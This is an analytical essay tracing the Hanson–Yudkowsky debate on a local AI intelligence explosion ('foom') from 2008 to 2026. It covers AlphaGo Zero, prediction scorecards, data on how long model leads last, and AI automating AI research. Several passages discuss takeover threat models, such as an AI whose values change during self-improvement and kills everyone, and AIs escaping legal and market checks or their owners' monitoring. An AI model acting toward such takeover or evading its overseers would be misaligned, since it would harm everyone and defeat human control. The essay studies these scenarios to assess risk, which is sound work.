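According to Hanson, people who expect a foom have to believe that a small team makes a big improvement to its AI's architecture, and that the better AI helps the team quickly find several related improvements. Or they have to believe that the AI passes some size at which its abilities jump. Over hours to months, everyone else improves much less, and the AI ends up better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, either stealing resources or inventing things.

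Hanson now defined architecture more loosely than he had in 2008, calling an architectural change "just a discrete change with big consequences". Almost any foom would begin with such a change, so his remaining doubts were whether changes that large exist and whether one team could keep them to itself.

The probability mattered to Hanson because of what it implied for policy. Firms and nations are already far more powerful than individuals, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. These checks might fail if one organisation outgrew all the others. In a follow-up, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he noted that foom was the most popular answer when he polled his Twitter followers on why AI risk should be a priority now. Some people had told him privately, however, that their worries did not depend on foom.

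### How AlphaGo Zero learned

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. An earlier AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, had already beaten some of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and random play. Its single neural network looked at a position and produced a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who would win. A search procedure used these to look ahead and arrive at better move probabilities, π. The program played both sides this way until the game ended with a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind then adjusted the network to reduce

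(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

The first term measures how wrong the network's prediction of the winner was, and the sum measures how far its moves were from those the search favored. DeepMind also added a small penalty on large network weights. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to copy.

AlphaGo Zero repeated this for three days and nearly five million games, at about 0.4 seconds per move, according to Freethought Blogs' *More AI self training victories* (2017). It then beat an earlier version trained on human games 100 games to none, using four of Google's specialised TPU chips against its opponent's 48. If a game lasts about 200 moves, five million games at 0.4 seconds per move amount to almost 13 years of play, so DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at once to finish in three days.

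### Yudkowsky's post

Yudkowsky commented on Facebook, and MIRI reposted his comment on 20 October. (Hanson dated the Facebook post to 17 October, but that was the day before DeepMind's announcement, so the post probably appeared slightly later.) In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) gave several reasons for calling the program "an element of evidence" for his side.

Yudkowsky put most weight on the fact that AlphaGo Zero discarded all human Go knowledge and played better. People had developed standard sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts taught children from an early age. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to prevent AI from gaining quickly in many fields at once. He recalled having said that human intelligence and accumulated human skills are both "crap", and thought the result had borne this out.

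The result shows that a machine could do without the human record in Go, but it is weaker evidence that the record was bad. DeepMind found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences during training before coming to prefer its own variants, and that its network agreed with professionals on about half of their moves, so much of what people had learned was apparently worth learning. The result is more useful as evidence that a machine could relearn this knowledge in days, which makes inherited knowledge a weaker barrier than Hanson had supposed, at least in a game.

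Yudkowsky also argued that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not pull far ahead, because adapting AI to any field should take many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, either Google had chips others could not get, or DeepMind was unusually skilled at using existing ideas, or both. His example of such an idea was ResNets, a design that makes very deep neural networks easier to train.

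That example also supports Hanson, since researchers at Microsoft had invented ResNets and published them. DeepMind published its own method too, and in May 2018 Facebook released an open-source program that was built on the same approach and had beaten four leading professionals. DeepMind's lead over a well-funded rival that wanted to copy it therefore lasted about seven months. A seven-month lead could still be decisive if the technology were improving itself, but AlphaGo Zero's lead gave DeepMind no power outside Go.

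The speed of the gains impressed Yudkowsky most. In two years, he wrote, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was hardly bothering any more. He had mostly argued for foom from self-improvement, but now concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". This changed his argument by separating rapid progress from the feedback loop that had been at its centre, and it lets people look for evidence before any machine can redesign itself.

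But Go programs rose quickly on a scale that measures only skill at Go. AlphaGo Zero improved its play but did not change the learning procedure that DeepMind's researchers had written. Its rating also climbed steeply at first and much more slowly later, as happens when each improvement leads to a smaller one.

### The assumption Yudkowsky wanted people to watch

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can play against itself. He guessed that someone on Hanson's side might now fall back on the claim that the real world may contain many facts that are very hard to learn. On this view, people have gathered these facts over centuries and learn them from one another, but AIs might be unable to absorb them quickly. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world ends if it is false, and asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against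 it.

The assumption is more reasonable than his wording suggests. AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of experience, which it could easily generate by playing against itself. Someone who played five games a day for fifty years would complete about 91,000 games, under 2% of the program's total. If a machine needed five million laboratory experiments to learn some part of biology, and a thousand laboratories each ran one a day, the work would take almost 14 years. An AI that could learn from far fewer examples, or from existing records, would avoid this delay, but AlphaGo Zero gives no evidence about whether that is possible.

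At the end of the post, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the range of views between his own and Hanson's. This weakens his claim slightly. His theory allowed for rapid gains but did not lead him to expect them, so AlphaGo Zero was not a successful prediction of his. The result still supports his side if it was less likely under Hanson's theory than under his.

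### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already answered on Facebook, and the day after MIRI's repost he wrote a longer reply. He repeated that the question was how fast one system could grow relative to the rest of the world, and said its abilities would have to cover a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He argued that progress had often been rapid in narrow fields but slow when averaged over all of them.

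Hanson then grouped AlphaGo Zero with other simple, general tools that computer scientists had been discovering for decades. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix inversion. These tools are useful in many fields, but together they had come nowhere near human-level general AI. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero's developers deserved "our praise and gratitude" for adding another such tool, but he doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed.

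Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But he argued that programmers solve most problems by combining many such tools, and that the main difficulty is usually managing the resulting complexity. He thought architecture mattered much less than a mass of detail in these large systems. He said he could be wrong if a few obvious combinations of simple tools were enough for nearly every job, because the first team to find the last missing tool might then foom. He did not think this was the case, but accepted that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

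The best objection to Hanson's reply came from a reader who said he was treating the result as almost no evidence. Earlier programs for games such as Go had relied on complicated combinations of parts, and AlphaGo Zero performed better after DeepMind removed many of them. Hanson had counted AlphaGo Zero as an addition to the toolbox, but it also replaced several tools already in it. If that kept happening at larger scales, the complexity Hanson's argument relied on would shrink as systems improved.

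Hanson compared the discovery of a new tool to a large terrorist attack. An attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every quiet day is weak evidence that they are not, and the whole record may show no change. A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose one person thinks that researchers find a major simple tool every five years on average, and another thinks they find one every two years. If discoveries arrive at random, k of them in T years change the odds in favour of the faster rate by a factor of

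2.5^k × e^(−0.3T)

| Record | Change in the odds of the faster rate |
|---|---|
| One major tool in 1 year | 1.9 times |
| One in 3 years | 1.0 times |
| Two in 3 years | 2.5 times |
| Four in 6 years | 6.5 times |

With one tool in three years, the evidence cancels out, as Hanson said. Another reader thought AlphaGo Zero was a third or fourth case, because similar neural networks had recently transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games. By that count, the evidence no longer cancels out. But the calculation covers only how often researchers find such tools, and Hanson's main claim was that no number of them would be enough without a lot of added detail.

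In December DeepMind described AlphaZero, which it could train on any two-player strategy game given the rules and, as *Truth From Zero?* (2017) put it, "copious hardware". AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which volunteers had refined for years. So the method worked beyond Go, and it beat a product of the kind of shared, gradual improvement that Hanson trusted. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to their program, and it returned to the top of computer chess. Hanson could reasonably cite that as an example of a new tool being added to an existing combination of tools.

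### What would have changed their minds

Hanson thought the best evidence was the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, of which the human brain was arguably one. While machines remained far below that level, people could study how complex the strongest and broadest existing machines were. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested two findings that would shift his own view the other way, both of which would be evidence by Hanson's standard. Scientists might reach a fairly confident consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or AI systems might grow steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

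Readers raised a problem with this standard. A trained network consists of a short program and millions of learned numbers. AlphaGo Zero was simple if only the program counts, but if the learned numbers count too, almost any capable network is complex, and no result of this kind could have been evidence against Hanson's view.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's theory implied that if even human-like general AI were going to be slow, limited to one field at a time, and dependent on parts from a large market, then narrower systems should already look that way. By that reasoning, Go programs that improved slowly, needed human games, and relied on components from many companies would have supported Hanson. But Yudkowsky did not name a result that would have changed his mind, and the only evidence he asked people to watch for was evidence against Hanson's side.

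### Yudkowsky from 2021 to 2025

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky held written conversations with researchers who disagreed with him. In one with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, he repeated his 2017 admission that reality had gone further than he had argued against Hanson. He had more evidence by then. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, could write, translate and answer questions after one round of training on text, so the evidence for rapid and general progress no longer came mainly from games. But GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had impressed Yudkowsky by learning without human games.

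Yudkowsky's main opponent in these conversations was Christiano, who expected AI to speed up the economy gradually before any machine could take over. In October, Yudkowsky described one item as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he wrote about EfficientZero, a program that learned each Atari game from about two hours of play. He said this result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time.

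EfficientZero is also relevant to the assumption Yudkowsky had asked people to watch. It suggested that better methods could greatly reduce the experience a machine needs, which Hanson's side would have to doubt. But a mostly academic team built it from a method DeepMind had published, so it is poor evidence that one laboratory could keep a lead. Yudkowsky cited it while arguing about Christiano's view, not as a point against Hanson.

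In a later written remark, Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would be capable enough to start a foom, and less sure the further below that level the AI was. He thought an AI that was in some sense less intelligent than a human might still start one if its parts were more separate and easier to test than a brain's. This largely restates the estimate in his 2013 report.

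Yudkowsky added that his uncertainty was no reason to think a foom requires an AI far above human level. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had scaled and generalised during the 2010s "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson, and he thought reality could exceed his expectations again. He was conceding an error in his 2008 picture and using it to strengthen his conclusion. That inference is reasonable about speed, but his picture could also have been wrong in other ways. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI is no reason to expect one project to capture the improvement, which was the point Hanson had disputed most.

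In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, about the first two thirds of the book repeat the story that Yudkowsky and others told on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story an AI's values become unrecognisable during a foom, and it kills everyone because keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to get what it wants.

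The book's conclusion is much stronger than the one Yudkowsky defended in 2008, when he thought that a foom was likely and that its result depended on whether someone had first made the AI friendly. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, the book claims that a superintelligence would kill every human being if it were built with methods and in circumstances much like today's. The reviewer agreed, but wanted to add "probably".

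This claim also depends less on the answer to Hanson's question. In 2008 it mattered a great deal whether one project would outgrow the others, because its goals would decide the future. The word "anyone" in the title means that it doesn't matter who builds the machine. If nobody can give such a machine safe goals, several laboratories that reach superintelligence together are no safer than one that gets there alone. Hanson would still object that people can use laws and markets to keep many competing AIs in check, as they now do with firms. To answer him, Yudkowsky no longer has to show that a single project would win, but he does have to show that AIs would escape those checks as a group.

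### Hanson from 2022 to 2026

Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *Foom Update*, published on Overcoming Bias on 6 May, because recent AI demonstrations had led some people to urge him to change his view. The post first describes the version of foom he rejected, in which a system improves by examining and modifying itself, and its values change greatly and unpredictably as a result. He again called this possible but unlikely, and said recent events had not made it seem more likely.

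Hanson acknowledged that the new systems used relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, and that they performed well on "an impressively wide range of tasks". This was relevant evidence by his 2017 standard, because the systems were among the broadest available and their design was simple. He did not apply that standard in 2022, and instead pointed out that the systems kept their values simple and separate from everything else and had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement".

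The change of test favours him, because a foom that works through self-modification covers fewer scenarios than the local explosion he had described in 2017, which could also start from a big innovation or from a system that passed some threshold of size. His observation about self-improvement was fair in 2022, though AI companies now use their own models heavily in research. His observation about values was doubtful even then. It fits a program like AlphaGo Zero, in which the goal of winning is a separate rule, but developers had already begun to shape the behaviour of language models by adjusting the same parameters that hold their knowledge, with no separate component for values.

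Hanson made one concession, writing that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not clearly more than in most earlier AI systems. In *The Age of Em* he had said that architecture made only a modest difference over sixty years of research. If the influence was also substantial in earlier systems, that statement was an underestimate, but he did not say he was withdrawing it.

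Hanson's strongest argument in the post was that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one is vastly ahead. This restates his 2008 position and adds a current observation. The evidence bears directly on a local explosion, though Yudkowsky could reply that small gaps before a takeoff are compatible with a large one during it.

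In early 2023 Hanson published a recap of his views on AI risk. He expected another transition to faster growth within the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade. This was slower than the few years at most he had allowed in 2008, and further from Yudkowsky's view. He also restated his comparison between AIs and organisations, and argued again that people usually learn to control things from experience with real examples. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, noted that the recap did not mention his doubts about software that rapidly surpasses human ability, which the critic considered a huge crux. If an AI can do that, people may not have long to learn from experience.

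Hanson supplied the missing argument that April. *What are reasonable AI fears?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his article of that name, in which he put the foom scenario at "much less than one percent probability overall". He doubted the technical part for three reasons. Advances in very large steps are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so an advance with all three properties should be rarer still. He also doubted that capable AIs naturally become agents with goals of their own, that their values change radically as they grow, and that owners who closely test and monitor very profitable AIs would fail to notice.

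Hanson's 2023 figure and the "under 1%" he gave in 2008 describe different events. In 2008 he estimated the chance that one hand-written AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. In 2023 he estimated the chance that this would happen and that the AI's goals would also change radically without its owners noticing. If the takeover alone had a 1% chance, and each of three further conditions had an even chance, the combined probability would be about 0.13%. Hanson could therefore have given the lower figure without becoming more sceptical about a local explosion.

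Multiplying the probabilities of rare properties also works only if the properties are roughly independent, and these may not be. If each occurred in one technology out of ten, and they were independent, all three would occur together in one out of a thousand. But a project that found a very large and broadly useful improvement would have an unusually good reason to hide it. Hanson had replied since 2014 that selling an improvement usually pays better than hiding it.

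Another of his posts moved further from the mechanics of takeoff. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"*, a LessWrong post, quotes his conclusion that fears about AI are "much more about change in general" than about AI in particular. He compared them to fears about letting in too many immigrants, or giving the young too much freedom to question tradition. This extends his August 2017 remark that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next and that the problem was "not obviously worth solving". He may often be right about why people worry, but his argument does not address how likely a foom is. It would not reassure someone who expects one, since immigrants and children do not outgrow the rest of the world in a month.

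By the autumn of 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, his term for harmful changes in a society's shared norms, and about the history of moral authority. He opened "Don't Other AIs", published on 25 September, by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how people usually come to treat others as outsiders. He did not mention AI in the title of any other post from those weeks.

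## What changed from round to round, and what the evidence shows

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the same few questions for fifteen years but seldom compared their latest answers with their earlier ones. The tables below do that for six questions. A blank cell means the debater made no clear statement on the question that round. The 2014 round was Hanson's review of Bostrom's book, so Yudkowsky has no column for it.

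| Hanson on | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a local explosion | Under 1% | "Small" | Unlikely, since growth has jumped only three times | Implausible | "Much less than" 1%, for a narrower event (2023) |
| Insights needed | More than twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness | Many powerful ones, which are rare | | Better versions of thousands of modules | Many simple tools and a mass of detail (2017) |
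| Hardware | | AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough | | Drives most software progress | |
| Content | Matters more than architecture; praised Cyc | The same, but Cyc may have had the wrong content | | The same, in the form of modules | Architecture has "a substantial influence" (2022) |
| Sharing between AIs | Gets easier as designs converge | Industry will impose common standards | Better sharing caused the past jumps in growth | Outsiders gain nearly as much from better tools | The best systems are barely ahead of the next best (2022) |
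| Arrival | Probably within a century; emulations in two to six decades | "Within a century" | | Software may rival people "in centuries" | Next jump in growth within a few centuries (2023) |

| Yudkowsky on | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a local explosion | "Likely" | "Very strong reason" to expect one | Expected, though a shared takeoff is "not completely unthinkable" | Disaster follows whoever builds the machine (2025) |
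| Insights needed | Deep ones; no number | About ten to build a mind, then one or two to dominate | Better algorithms bring the largest gains; no number | |
| Hardware | A desktop computer could run a human-level mind | Chips are far faster than neurons | Algorithms matter more, but a project might need huge hardware | Recent results needed huge computing power because researchers are limited (2021) |
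| Content | A well-designed mind learns what it needs | An AI takes it from the Internet | Easier to relearn than to import from another AI | Accumulated human skill is "crap" (2017) |
| Sharing between AIs | Improvements "stay put" if designs remain varied | AI projects are like separate species | Sharing sped up chess programs, and designs may become less varied | |
| Arrival | Probably within a century | No date | Nobody knows which decade | Much sooner, as others describe his view |

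In every round, Hanson thought a local explosion very unlikely, and Yudkowsky expected one in 2008, 2011 and 2013. Their answers to the other questions changed more, often without either man pointing it out.

### Shifts that are easy to miss

Hanson's timeline for machine intelligence grew much longer. In 2008 he thought it was more likely than not to arrive within a century. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011), he expected a good deal of society's knowledge and intelligence to move into machines "in the near future, within a century". In his 2014 review he wrote that software would keep improving and might rival human abilities "in centuries".

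These statements can be reconciled, because the earlier dates covered every route to machine intelligence, including emulations, while the 2014 remark covered only software that people write. But in 2008 he thought the next jump in growth might come within a century, and by 2023 he expected it within a few centuries, so his whole timetable seems to have moved later. He did not mention his earlier dates in the 2014 review.

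He also said at Jane Street that "pure computation isn't, in our world, that big an advantage in doing innovation", but four days later he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. The two remarks can both be true, since the first was about innovation in general and the second about AI. But only the second was a useful forecast of how AI would advance, and most of the credit he now gets for foreseeing the importance of computing power depends on it.

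Yudkowsky's view of hardware changed more. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scores both men's predictions, quotes his rough 2008 estimate that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could manage with much less hardware. In 2013 he still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms", but could not rule out that a large agency would run its project on enormous amounts of hardware from the start. By his written conversation with Richard Ngo in 2021, he accepted that many interesting results had come from using huge amounts of computing power. He blamed the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and denied that computer science required so much.

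That explanation could be right, but it is hard to test. Someone could confirm it only by writing a human-level program for an old desktop, and failed attempts can't refute it. Yudkowsky has since called for international law to ban very large clusters of AI chips. The post takes this as a sign that he changed his mind, because a ban would push researchers towards better algorithms. He could also support a ban because current methods need the clusters, so banning them would slow AI development for a while.

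The 2011 debate included an argument about sharing between AI projects that was easy to check later. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members. He thought a project could use only published work and its own code without suffering as a country does when it cuts itself off from world trade. Hanson answered that researchers who build demonstrations can ignore one another, but industries cannot. The first car makers did not have to match existing roads and filling stations, but once there was an automobile industry, suppliers and repair shops had to fit together. He expected the same of an economy of smart machines.

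### Foom is not the same as doom

Readers often compare the two men by the probability they give to "doom", usually meaning that AI destroys humanity. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's figure at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 99%. One commenter recalled Hanson saying on Twitter that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was about 30%, but had no link. Another thought Hanson's figure was close to 100% over a longer period, because he expects machines to replace people eventually, though he does not regard that as a disaster. The post's author then added that Hanson's figure might be only somewhat lower than Yudkowsky's, and that the two men seemed to mean different things by "doom".

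The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(doom) = P(foom) × P(doom if foom) + P(no foom) × P(doom if no foom)

Suppose a foom has a 1% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, and the chance of extinction without one is 30%. The total chance of extinction is then about 31%, and the foom contributes only one percentage point. Someone could also expect a foom but not doom, if they thought the project would first solve the problem of giving its AI good goals. So we can infer very little about how dangerous Hanson thinks AI is from his 2008 estimate of "under 1%" for a foom.

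### The 2023 scorecard

To avoid picking only good or only bad predictions, the 2023 post's author took them all from the book edition of the debate. The author included claims on which the fifteen years after the debate had produced strong evidence, preferred those that Hanson or Yudkowsky had repeated, and worded each so that Yudkowsky would agree and Hanson would disagree. Each prediction was scored for the man whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened. The author admitted to skimming parts of the book and thought the most likely mistake was missing something important.

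| Claim | Winner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Modern AI has no need of Cyc's knowledge |
| AI will come before emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI is well on its way, and emulations seem as distant as in 2008 |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers reuse trained networks, and most use one design |
| Improvements in one project will not help others much | Hanson | A better design helps with speech, images and text alike |
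| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on much larger training runs |
| Human knowledge matters little, given the right architecture | No call | AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models depend on it |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | No call | Yudkowsky probably never predicted this clearly |

The author concluded that Hanson's record was probably a little better, and that a reader could reasonably put the result anywhere from a draw to a large win for Hanson. Hanson won three of the five claims that had a winner, but two of his wins, both on sharing, are nearly the same question. If they count as one, each man won two claims, and the verdict depends on how much each claim matters. The author gave computing power more weight than Cyc.

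Some of these claims are more relevant to foom than others. The two on sharing bear directly on whether one project could keep its gains, and Hanson won both. Cyc is better evidence about whether people can usefully type knowledge into a machine than about whether knowledge matters. On emulations, Astral Codex Ten also thought that the faster progress of machine learning made Hanson's position less relevant. He did get a forecast wrong, but emulation was also the one case in which he found a sudden jump plausible, so its falling behind machine learning removes an exception to his main argument.

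The author also concluded that Hanson was right to rely on concepts that had already made successful predictions. Yudkowsky had reasoned about computing power from human evolution and skull size, and his expectations mostly failed. Hanson had used economics to predict that designs would converge and that advances would spill over to competitors, and both happened. This is good evidence that economics helps predict how AI techniques spread, but weaker evidence for Hanson's method as a whole, because he also favoured emulations and admired Cyc.

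### Objections about sharing

Commenters argued at length about whether one neural network can use what another has learned. According to the post, developers adapt language models to images without much difficulty, and people can merge two image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, if they have a common origin. One commenter was surprised to see Hanson judged the winner on this point. The commenter wrote that two language models can learn from each other's output but not from each other's internals, and that developers train almost every large model from scratch.

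Others replied that averaging works for language models too, if the two models began with the same weights and went through the same early training. The objector thought that this ruled out most pairs of large models. Another participant described experiments in which engineers joined a vision network to a separately trained language model with only a linear mapping. Hobbyists were also training versions of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on text that GPT-4 had written. One commenter suggested that people rarely join two language models because both were trained on much the same text, so joining them would add little.

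Yudkowsky's example of two AIs that form different concepts of an apple holds up better than the scorecard implies. Separately trained models do have different internal languages, although the linear mapping suggests that translating between them can be easy. But a rival can catch up without reading a leader's internal language, by reading papers, hiring staff and training on the leader's output, and this is enough for Hanson's argument.

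A commenter also thought that the post had misread Yudkowsky's claim about improvements. The commenter took him to be describing an AI that finds a better way to think and modifies its own mind to use it. The closest equivalent in a neural network is a change to its weights, and a change that helps one network is almost useless in another. If he meant that, nothing has refuted him yet, but nothing has confirmed him either, since the improvements that now spread between developers are mostly ones that people can write down.

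### Objections about computing power

The post dates the recent growth of AI from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its designers used mostly existing ideas but ran a much larger network than usual on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

One commenter argued that researchers' time had held AI back more than hardware. If someone had sent today's chips back to 2008, the commenter reasoned, researchers would still have needed many years to work out what to do with them, but with the research papers instead, people could have built something like an early language model within a year. This is a fair point about what was scarce in 2008, but it does not show that the desktop estimate was right, because the commenter's researchers would have had to build a supercomputer.

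Another participant noted that a laptop can run a language model even though training one takes a supercomputer, which seemed a small point in Yudkowsky's favor. The author replied that the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and that a mind that cannot keep learning lacks a large part of intelligence.

The most useful figures in the thread cover 2012 to 2020. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match AlexNet by a factor of about 44, while the computing power used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for under 30% of the combined gain. Commenters disputed the factor of 44. One called it a measure of compression on a single task, and another cited estimates that algorithms and computing power contributed about equally in computer vision.

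These figures also qualify Hanson's success. The commenter who supplied them guessed that computing power had become less than 44 times cheaper over the period. If so, cheaper hardware explains only a small part of a 10,000-fold increase, and developers must have spent at least 200 times as much on each run. Hanson had predicted that falling prices would let people run old methods with more computing power, but rising budgets contributed more. This makes it harder for a small team in a basement to compete, as he expected, but gives less reason to rule out a very rich project pulling ahead by outspending its rivals.

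### Objections about knowledge and generality

Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 was a point in his favour, because Hanson had thought that AI would need separate training for many fields. He recalled arguing against Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The post's author searched the book for this argument and could not find it. The closest passage is a prediction that a machine able to do biology research at a human level could learn many other jobs, which is a claim about breadth rather than simple design.

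The book contains a clearer disagreement over how many insights AI needs. The author thought Hanson was winning, since Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter answered that the transformer, the network design behind both models, was one simple idea, and that most of the difference between the two came from computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter expected someone to match GPT-4 with very simple code within two or three years. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the idea was simple but making it work at scale took a great many people.

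The author contrasted AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human knowledge, with later systems that needed it. DeepMind's StarCraft II program started from records of human games. The author said the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned by playing against itself. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and the report on Google's PaLM 2 listed 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section.

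Hanson had argued at Jane Street that if people with slightly better brains were left alone in a forest, ordinary humans would outcompete them, because ordinary humans have everything their civilisation has built up. Language models support him on the value of that inheritance, since their knowledge came from people. But at the same event Yudkowsky had described an AI that absorbs a great deal of information from the Internet very quickly, and language models absorbed theirs in roughly this way, in months.

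One commenter would call only two matters settled, one in each man's favor. Yudkowsky had a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. On each, the commenter wrote, one man was basically right and the other "clearly super wrong". This verdict is better than the overall score because it separates the speed and breadth of AI progress from the question of who controls it, and Hanson's advantage is on the matters closest to locality.

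### How long anyone has stayed ahead

The 2023 post could offer little evidence on whether one developer was pulling away from the rest. Epoch AI has since measured how long each model held first place on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

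GPT-4's lead is the most interesting case. OpenAI had the best model for almost a year, and competitors still caught up. A lead that long would be decisive if each model did most of the work of building the next, but GPT-4 could do very little of it. This shows that a year's lead need not grow when people do the research, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky would have denied.

The seven-week figure also understates how long a company stays in front, because it measures individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, and OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. From June to November 2025, three OpenAI models led in turn for another 161 days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them.

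The size of a lead matters more than its length, and recent leads have been small. In Epoch's data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second with 161.0. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

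Developers that publish their models' weights are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI has also found that every model to take first place since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

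All this fits Hanson's expectation that rivals copy quickly, and it counts against the idea that AI projects would stay as isolated as species. But it is weak evidence about a takeoff itself. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a company that kept a much better one to itself, as the winner does in Yudkowsky's local scenario. The same lag also gives the leader a larger advantage when ability grows faster. If ability doubles once a year, a lag of four months puts the leader about 26% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times ahead, and if it doubles every week, about 130,000 times. Hanson expected doubling times in that range after the next jump in growth, so his case requires the lag to shrink, and the data from 2023 to 2026 cannot show whether it would.

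### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Yudkowsky's argument depends on what happens once AI does the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

Anthropic published data on the automation of its own research in September 2026. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from under 1% in February. More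 than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5.

The increase is large, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much research could speed up. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the collaborative work also went twice as fast, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. These figures rest on guesses about time saved, which Anthropic's percentages don't measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now review code more slowly than Claude writes it, so human review has become the constraint.

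The measurements are also uncertain. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. Claude may also have started with the easiest tasks, in which case the remaining 74% would be harder to hand over.

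Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. This resembles the workforce of copies that Shulman imagined in 2008. In 2013, Yudkowsky ranked adding more minds below making better ones, so by his account the number of agents is a poor guide to how close a foom is. A better sign would be a model that designs a clearly better successor with little human help.

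Bostrom's crossover, the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, is also hard to read from the index. A person who chooses the right research question may contribute more than an agent that runs a hundred experiments, and the index does not account for this difference. A share of 26% therefore does not necessarily mean the system is a quarter of the way to crossover.

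*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the information comes from companies, which choose what to release.

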